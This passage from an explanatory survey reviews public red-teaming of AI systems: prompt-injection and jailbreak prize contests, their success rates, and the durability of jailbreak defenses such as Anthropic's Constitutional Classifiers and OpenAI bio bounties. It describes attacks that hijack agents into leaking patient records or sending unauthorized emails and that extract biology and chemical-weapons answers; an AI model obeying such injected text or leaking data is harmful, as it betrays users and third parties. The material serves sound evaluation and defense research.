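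The 2024 results don't provide a robustness estimate either. The count of 200 reports depends on the prizes, the judges' patience and how much the model card claimed. But each accepted report made a specific claim about one known system that others can check against the raw data the organizers released. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the emphasis on process and rigor a step in the right direction, but still listed what red teaming measures among the open questions.

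Checking reports this way took a lot of expert work. McGregor and colleagues compared each report to a small peer review, and some reports required legal or chemical knowledge. On the second day, the judges began requiring reports in English because they had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. That made their work manageable but excluded failures that occur only in other languages.

### Later public events

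After running both events, Cattell argued in the *Almanack* that the public can't properly red-team an AI model while the documentation of what it should do is fragmented and the tests behind that documentation are inadequate. The third event, in 2025, therefore targeted the tests themselves. AI Village offered bounties for evidence that an evaluation was incomplete or wrong, after finding in 2024 that faulty evaluations could make a model card falsely reassuring.

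In the fall of 2024, an online exercise kept the 2023 format but narrowed the tasks. Humane Intelligence, Chowdhury's organization, ran it with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and opened it to any adult living in the United States. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. Because each application had a defined job, what counted as a failure was clearer than in 2023. The organizers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers to test office software in person, so skill varied less but far fewer people took part.

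HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a 2025 contest with more than 200 players and reports the share of active players who completed each task. That share fell from about 98% on the introductory task to about 34% on the final, multi-step task. Completion rates are easier to interpret than acceptance rates because they count players who tried and failed. They still depend on who takes part, and in this contest about a third of the players solved everything while many solved very little. Prize contests have since grown much larger, and one that Gray Swan (2025) ran that spring drew 1.8 million attempts.

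Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held its first red teaming challenge in late 2024. More than 350 participants from nine countries tested four models for bias in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA ran a second challenge in 2026, and its *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) compares attempts to extract protected information in two languages. The English attempt succeeded after 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, while one simple question in Khmer worked immediately. IMDA suggested that the model, which had probably seen less Khmer in training, did not recognize that different phrases referred to the same secret. This is a single comparison, and different players may have made the two attempts, but the gap is large enough to justify a test with the same requests in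 both languages.

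## What have prize contests against language models and agents found since 2023?

Contestants have broken nearly every model and defense they were given, although most attempts failed. In the contests that published enough data, roughly 1% to 8% of attempts succeeded. In two notable exceptions, both from 2025, nobody got past a stack of defenses around one small OpenAI model, and contestants hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. The best recent models resist attacks better than older ones, but a model's size doesn't reliably predict its resistance.

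### HackAPrompt and the SaTML capture-the-flag

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a contest in which a model was given a task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and contestants had to make it print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. A program could check the results, so the contest didn't need human graders, unlike that year's DEF CON event. More than 2,800 people competed for $37,500 in prizes. Within days they had solved nine of the ten challenges, although the organizers had believed the setups were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution.

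People tried 560,161 prompts on the contest's test page, and 7.7% worked. The success rate was 83.2% for the 41,596 prompts they entered for points, presumably because most people entered only prompts they had already seen succeed.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest between defenders and attackers at the SaTML conference. Teams submitted 72 defenses meant to stop GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 from revealing a six-character secret. Each defense could combine written instructions to the model with filters on its answers. The organizers accepted 44 after checking that the model could still answer ordinary questions. Attackers broke all 44 at least once. The three winning defenses all used decoy secrets, which slowed attackers until they learned to recognize the decoys.

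### Success per attempt, per participant and per target

In the SaTML data, the attack success rate depends heavily on the unit counted. Attackers extracted a secret in only 4% of the 137,063 chats. But of the 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defense it tried, 610 (51%) eventually ended in success, and every target was broken at least once.

The attack success rate per attempt includes beginners, idle experiments and early drafts, so it tends to make a system look safe. The rate per participant is closer to the chance that a determined attacker eventually succeeds. The rate per target shows whether any participant could succeed, which matters most for a widely used product because one successful attacker can share the method.

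A low rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate, this comes to 63% after 100 attempts, 95% after 300 and 99.3% after 500.

Real attempts are not fully independent, though. An overall success rate of 1% could also come from 100 targets attacked equally often, if every attempt succeeds against one target and none succeeds against the rest. Repeating the same attempts against any of the other 99 would gain an attacker nothing. The formula is therefore most reliable when the rate comes from a single target and the attempts differ from one another.

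### Microsoft's LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested defenses as well as models, using a simulated assistant that read emails for a user. A contestant wrote one of the emails and won if the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. Contestants knew which defense they were facing and learned how far each email had got toward this goal, but never saw the assistant's reply. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions in two phases.

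In the first phase, about 3,000 of 370,724 submissions, or 0.8%, succeeded. Another 21,400 made the assistant send the required message but set off a detector, which counted as a failure. The detectors stopped nearly nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

Teams often worked on one level until they solved it and then reused the same attack on others, which distorts the success rate per submission. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore preferred to measure what share of the teams that tried a level solved it. The table gives this share for the GPT-4o-mini assistant at level 4, where attackers also had to steal a figure from another email. The last column covers all four levels but includes only teams that eventually succeeded.

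| Defense | Teams that got through, level 4 | Average submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting, which marks off outside text and tells the model not to obey it | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker, which checks the model's internal activity for a change of task | 44% | 159 |
| A second language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of these together | 17% | Not reported |

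The number of submissions teams needed varied widely. For the judge, the mean was 506 and the standard deviation was 948, so some teams needed far more than the average.

For the second phase, the organizers strengthened the detectors, added defensive instructions and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. No team then got past all the defenses combined when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, but at least three did when it ran on Phi-3, a small open model, so the result depended on the model as well as the defenses. The second phase drew a quarter as many submissions as the first.

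When the organizers ran the detectors together on 1,000 real office emails from the energy company Enron, 10% of the emails set off a false alarm. The organizers considered this rate too high for real use without further adjustment.

### Contests against agents

The largest contest, run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, lasted from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated settings. In one, a contestant had to make an agent acting as a medical clerk disclose another patient's records. An automated judge ruled on each entry, and contestants could appeal to experts at government institutes. Gray Swan paid prizes to 161 people from a pool of $171,800.

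Contestants made the agents break their rules more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. Zou and colleagues report a higher overall rate of 12.7% because they divided by user sessions, which apparently contained several attempts each. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behavior tested.

The organizers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. One attempt got the model to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the settings, depending on the model, and ten attempts brought most models close to 100%. All of these attacks had already worked on some model, so the figures apply to an attacker who already has a good collection of known attacks.

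The successor contest, from Dziemian and colleagues, was smaller and covered only indirect prompt injection. It offered $40,000, and 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Contestants knew more than real attackers usually would, because they could see the agent's prior conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed at least once in each of the main contest's 37 scenarios. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models did best, co-wrote the paper. But contestants saw the models only under false names, so they had no easy way to favor a sponsor.

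The Opus figures show how the formula for repeated attempts can mislead. The model faced about 12,000 attempts, or an average of 324 per scenario. If each had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about seven of the 37 scenarios would have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Contestants may have neglected some scenarios, but some were probably also much harder to break than others. An overall rate of 0.5% therefore understates the risk in the scenarios that are easiest to break and overstates it in the hardest.

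Attacks that beat strong models also tended to work on weak ones. Attacks that had broken Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. Zou and colleagues saw a similar pattern.

Many successful attacks may exploit the same weakness. In the contest of Dziemian and colleagues, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organizers had removed only exact duplicates. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, Zorz (2026) reported on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a bigger collection may repeat the same attack many times.

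NIST, the US standards agency, recommends such contests for assessing how secure current AI systems are. But Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use, since contestants spread their efforts unevenly. The rates are more useful for ranking models, as most models had a similar number of attackers.

| Contest | Attempts | Successful attempts | What remained unbroken |
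|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | 560,161 | 7.7% | One challenge of ten |
| SaTML capture-the-flag, 2024 | 137,063 | 4.0% | Nothing |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase, 2024–25 | 370,724 | 0.8% | Not reported |
| Agent contest of Zou and colleagues, 2025 | About 1,800,000 | 3.4% | Nothing |
| Indirect injection contest of Dziemian and colleagues, 2025 | 271,588 | 3.2% | Up to 24 of 37 scenarios, depending on the model |

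### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues' contest is the best available comparison of human and automated attackers, because both attacked some of the same published defenses. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in 40 challenges. Each challenge used a task from AgentDojo, a standard test in which an agent handles email, messages or travel bookings and reads text that an attacker has altered. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defense. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (short pieces of text), and the shortest one in each challenge won $200.

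The organizers ran the same task with and without each of five defenses. MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions, lowered the attack success rate per submission for five of six models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, the rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, a filter, the rate rose for five of six models, in one case from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack, so the increases probably reflect who attacked each version and what they had already learned. This makes success rates per submission a poor way to compare defenses.

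Nasr and colleagues state that contestants beat every challenge, but some of their published success rates are 0.0%, including those for Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON and GPT-5 with a filter from the company Protect AI. Rounding may explain this, since one success in more than 2,000 submissions would appear as 0.0%. The tables also seem to use a stricter test, in which the agent had to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's. GPT-5's rate was also 0.0% without the Protect AI filter, so the filter does not explain that result.

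The automated attacker was a search program that used one language model to generate attacks and another to score the results. It built on the most promising attacks for up to 800 queries. The table compares this attacker with AgentDojo's fixed attack. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every column except the last.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Search succeeded, GPT-5 Mini |
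|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the outside text) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

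PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely but failed against most searches. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a defense.

People and the search program both attempted 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29, while the program succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the humans because it sets up to several hundred people against a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two succeeded on less than the program did. The crowd's advantage therefore came largely from having many independent attackers, and running the program many times might have closed much of the gap.

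Automated attackers have also improved since then. In July 2026, *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had built an automated attacker to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, and that the attacker worked too well to release. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), the system uses self-play, in which AI models improve by competing against each other. Human attackers may no longer have the advantage that Nasr and colleagues found in 2025.

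### OpenAI's contest on an open-weight model

OpenAI's 2025 contest rewarded new discoveries rather than the number of successful attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the contest opened on Kaggle on August 5, the day OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Anyone could download the model's weights, so contestants had far more access than in the other contests. Weedon (2025) noted in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices* that the $500,000 prize fund was for "novel" vulnerabilities, which nobody had identified before. A panel of judges picked ten winners.

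MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that the contest drew more than 5,900 participants and ranked over 600 entries. It produced no success rate, because each team chose its own target and method. MCML's own team studied weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model reasoning about a request before answering. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner, one of the teams that presented at the closing event, singled out an entry that got around the model's instruction hierarchy. This hierarchy is the model's training to put the developer's rules above a user's wishes.

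The company Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, concluded that developers need to test whole agents, not only the models inside them. In its study of the model, *Mind the Gap* (2025), attacks on the model alone succeeded 39.5% of the time, but some goals that those attacks never achieved became achievable when the model ran as an agent. A contest that tests only a chatbot could miss these vulnerabilities.

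### Did newer or larger models resist better?

Newer models often resisted attacks better, but not always. Dziemian and colleagues replayed a fixed set of successful attacks and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, Gemini 3 Pro had not been in the contest, so nobody had designed attacks against it. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed LLMail-Inject attacks on models that the contest had not used. The assistant sent an unauthorized email 58% of the time with GPT-4o, 47% with GPT-5 mini and 22.8% with GPT-5 using extended reasoning.

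These replays also show how much a fixed benchmark can understate a model's vulnerability. On several older agent benchmarks, the attack success rate against GPT-5 was at most 0.2%. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate was below 5% on earlier tests but 32% on the LLMail-Inject attacks.

Later models did even better against 500 new attacks that GPT-5.4 wrote using patterns from the contest. The attacks succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.4 wrote each attack once and didn't revise the failures, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

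Every model failed on every behavior in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, while Opus 4.5 withstood the attacks in most scenarios in its second contest later that year. Some of this apparent progress may come from differences between the contests. The earlier one had about four times as many attempts per model, and the later one usually required attackers to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack.

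Neither a model's size nor its general capability predicted its resistance to attack well. Zou and colleagues described GPT-4.5 as ten times larger than GPT-4o but found no matching gain in robustness. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than Nova 1 Premier. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

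Within the Claude family, more capable models resisted attacks better, with attack success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, but Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability. Extra reasoning lowered Kimi K2's failure rate on replayed attacks from 35% to 30%, while Zou and colleagues found almost no benefit for OpenAI's o3-mini.

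The contests are continuing with newer systems. In October 2026, Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company had redesigned its arena around agents and was offering $300,000 in prizes.

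## How long did jailbreak defenses last when their makers paid for breaks?

Anthropic opened its first practical jailbreak defense to public testing in February 2025, and it lasted five days before someone got past it on all eight forbidden questions. An earlier prototype had withstood two months of paid attacks, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on a version from January 2026 without finding what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. OpenAI has run similar bounties since July 2025 but does not seem to have published any results.

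### How the classifiers work

Anthropic's defense, Constitutional Classifiers, adds two models to a chatbot that already has safety training. One screens the user's message and the other the chatbot's answer, and either can block the exchange.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both classifiers on synthetic data. They started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that separates permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, from forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers then translated and rephrased these examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

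The output classifier can't wait for the full answer, because users see each word as the chatbot writes it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the chatbot if the estimate passes a threshold. Its training minimizes

L = λ · L_next + Σₜ L_BCE(y, pₜ)

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, pₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens, and L_BCE is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from *y*. L_next, weighted by λ, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which helps prevent overfitting. Late in training, pₜ becomes the highest estimate so far instead of the latest one, because the system cannot reverse a decision to stop.

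Sharma and colleagues measured how much each part of the defense contributed, using a sample of prompts from their first bounty. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers only 16% of the time, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers.

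### The 2024 bounty

The first bounty ran on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of those invited were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the model answered. An automated grader accepted an answer if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

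Participants submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. No report had answers to all ten questions, but nine reports had answers to more than six. When the graders required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best report had answers to five, and the best participant got six across several reports.

Anthropic's headline figure of more than 3,000 hours is the low end of an uncertain estimate. Sharma and colleagues' best estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warned that this estimate might be too high because they had calibrated it with participants' own reports.

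One report seemed to answer every question. A fault in the deployment had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a universal jailbreak because the classifier had worked. That makes sense in a test of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed. However, Sharma and colleagues also found that the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so many of the accepted answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

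### The public test of February 2025

A defense that refuses 44% of traffic is too restrictive to use, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version that raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and its compute use by 23.7%. In an automated test, it reduced the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers, apparently this cheaper version. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question related to chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. The same number of people, 339, passed the first level, so the participant count may leave out anyone who didn't.

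Four entrants passed all eight levels, all in the last two of the seven days. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. It called Hunter Senft-Grupp's method borderline, partly because some questions required substantial changes to it. Valen Tagliabue, who finished first, and Andres Aldana did not use a universal method.

Anthropic began the test without a cash prize, then on February 5 offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It later paid the other two finishers too, for a total of $55,000. All four finished after the offer, but they had also had more time by then, so the dates don't show whether the offer helped them finish.

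Participants broke the public version after roughly as many hours as the prototype had withstood. One likely reason is that the prototype blocked many more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. Participants in the public test also got quick feedback from an automated grader, whereas most bounty participants could revise a report only once. Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker would have no such grader and would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they were right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product it could have investigated repeat offenders and fixed weaknesses, but real attackers could also have taken longer than a week.

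The grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results, and regraded submissions from the two people who had reached the last level but not passed it.

### One answer, every answer or one method

Whether a defense survived depends on what counts as a break.

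| What counts as a break | 2024 prototype, ten questions | Public test, eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to one question | More than 30 reports answered the easiest question | 339 people passed the first level |
| Answers to every question, by any mix of methods | Nobody at full detail; the best participant answered six | Four entrants |
| One method that answers every question | Nobody | One entrant, and one borderline case |

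Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He argued that a method working on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. The bounty did pay for such partial breaks, but Anthropic left them out of its headline.

Sharma and colleagues chose the criterion because they were most worried about people without scientific training. Such a person would need help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a few scattered answers would be of little use. In their illustrative model of a multi-step process, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, like the best bounty participant, has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting one at all ten steps.

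The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but in the bounty more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest. Someone who needed only the easier answers, or could find the harder ones elsewhere, would do much better than 0.6%. The criterion is also of little use for assessing experts, who may need help with only one step.

### Anthropic's later systems

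In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later that month, it moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems that Anthropic had tested this way. They mainly counted *high-risk vulnerabilities*, attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This measure partly addresses Willison's objection because it includes attacks that fail on one or two questions.

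| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost, oldest system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

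The four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find, according to their finders. The only one against the second system took 100 hours. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of the third, but expert testers outside the program succeeded with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty's result therefore depended partly on who had been invited.

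The main change after the oldest system was to judge each answer together with the question that prompted it, since some answers look harmless alone. The newest system first uses a linear probe, a very cheap classifier that reads numbers the chatbot computes anyway while writing its answer. If the probe is suspicious, which happens with about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines their raw scores:

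final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage only triggers a second check. The whole system refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. This is the lowest rate of the four, but the numbers are small. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, participants would be expected to find about 1.1 universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, with roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none. Cunningham and colleagues had also raised the top reward to $35,000 and given participants sample questions with grading guides. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, which makes the low rate stronger evidence of the system's robustness.

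In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that a fully automated attack had beaten both Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier, though it triggered many flags in the process.

### A narrow break of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it reported that participants in an outside bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The bounty tested classifiers meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

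Three days later, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic described the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak," according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The earlier safeguards had passed the bounty's test, but a narrower bypass took the model offline for almost three weeks, until access resumed on July 1. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak as of June 30.

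Anthropic also disputed a second reported break. According to Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, the company concluded that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. In July, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks on which universality is only one of four factors. The others are how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover.

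Other tests that summer gave mixed results. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns. Getting some information is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, so a model could withstand a bounty and still fail a test like Cisco's.

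A bounty also covers only the version that participants attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a less capable model. The update made Fable 5 more useful but also changed the defense. That month, Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported a gap in filtering that had lasted 11 months. A perfect classifier would not have helped in those conversations, and bounty participants could not have found the gap by attacking a guarded model.

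### OpenAI's bounties and their missing results

OpenAI's first biology bounty, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), opened in July and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that made ChatGPT agent answer all ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would receive $10,000.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), announced that September, kept the same rewards but required the universal prompt to work without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* opened in April 2026 with five questions and no fixed prize for using several prompts. A universal jailbreak should be easier with five questions than with ten, if the questions are equally hard. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

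OpenAI didn't say in its July 2026 announcement whether anyone had won an earlier round. The higher reward doesn't show whether anyone had. OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had succeeded or because more capable models had made a break more dangerous.

Participants can't supply the missing details, because they have to sign nondisclosure agreements. In the first three rounds, these covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI has good reason to keep working jailbreaks and dangerous answers secret. It could still publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and the most questions any of them got the model to answer, as Anthropic did for its 2024 bounty.

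Vetting also affects the results. Anthropic selected its 2024 participants for experience, available time and ethical judgment, and OpenAI invites trusted specialists and reviews other applicants. Vetting keeps dangerous material away from people who might misuse it, but the testers may then differ from the attackers the defense is meant to stop. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that their participants represented only some of the possible adversaries.

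## How do a contest's rules decide which defenses look robust?

The rules determine which failures count and how well attackers can prepare, and changing either can change the winner. If the organizers of the 2017 NIPS competition had ranked defenses by their worst result instead of their average, TSAIL's winning denoiser would have placed behind at least four other entries. In general, limiting attackers' access to the defenses favors those that clean images or add randomness, while giving attackers full knowledge favors adversarial training.

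### Averages and worst cases

After the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated how accurate each defense was against the attack that hurt it most.

| Place | Defense | Average over all attacks | Worst single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL's denoiser | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | Median filter | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes's entry | 87.2% | 53.6% |
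| 56 | Organizers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Moraes scored higher against its most damaging attack than any other defense did against its own, but it came 24th because defenses were ranked by their average over 145 attacks. A defense that got every image wrong against one attack would have lost at most 0.7 points, and TSAIL won by 3.0. The average also included targeted attacks, which made up 65 of the 156 attack entries and which the organizers described as much weaker.

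A worst-case score also has a weakness, because it depends on whether any attacker prepared for the defense being scored. Moraes may have done well partly because few attackers practiced on a similar network. But *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* argues that a model with a low average risk may still have a very poor worst case, which matters where one failure could be catastrophic.

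The stricter rule of CAAD 2018 counts an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose three attacks each alter the same 100 images. Against defense A, the first attack fails on every image, the second succeeds on 10, and the third succeeds on those 10 and 50 others. Against defense B, each attack succeeds on 30 images, with no overlap. Under this rule, A loses 60 images and B loses 90.

| Accuracy | Defense A | Defense B |
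|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 100% | 70% |
| Attack 2 | 90% | 70% |
| Attack 3 | 40% | 70% |
| Mean over attacks | **77%** | 70% |
| Worst single attack | 40% | **70%** |
| Worst attack for each image | **40%** | 10% |

The mean describes an attacker who picks a method at random. The worst single attack describes one who picks the best method but has to use it on every image. An attacker with a copy of the model can do better by trying all three on each image and keeping whatever works, so the last row is the most realistic for white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommended this rule, though they noted that in practice it often gives nearly the same result as the worst single attack. Adding attacks can lower this score but never raise it, so scores from contests with different numbers of attacks are hard to compare.

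Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, objected to how DEEPSEC, a system for comparing attacks and defenses, averaged its results over attacks. On CIFAR-10, the NAT defense had the highest average, although other researchers' attacks had shown that it was less robust than the method of Mądry and colleagues. DEEPSEC also averaged over different kinds of limit on the attacker. A score of 60% therefore described an attacker who, unlike any real one, picks a limit at random, then an attack at random, and fails 60% of the time.

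A defense's score can also depend on the other defenses in the contest. In the 2020 malware contest, a defense's evasion rate was the percentage of files that evaded it, out of all working files that evaded at least one defense. *Against All Odds* gives the rates as 23% for PEberus, 58% for Ceschin and Botacin's defense and 94% for the organizers' baseline. The first two rates add up to 81%, so at least 19% of the files evaded only the baseline. Without the baseline, those files would not have counted, and the same PEberus defense would have had a rate of at least 28% (23/81).

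### The median rule of 2018

Brendel and colleagues scored defenses in the NeurIPS 2018 contest by distance. For each image, they took the smallest change with which any of the five best attacks fooled the model, and then took the median over all images:

score = medianₛ [ minₐ d(s, ŝₐ) ]

Here *s* is an original image, ŝₐ is the altered version from attack *a*, and *d* is the L2 distance between them. The minimum is strict because one successful attack is enough, but the median is lenient because it is unaffected by how easily the model fails on almost half the images.

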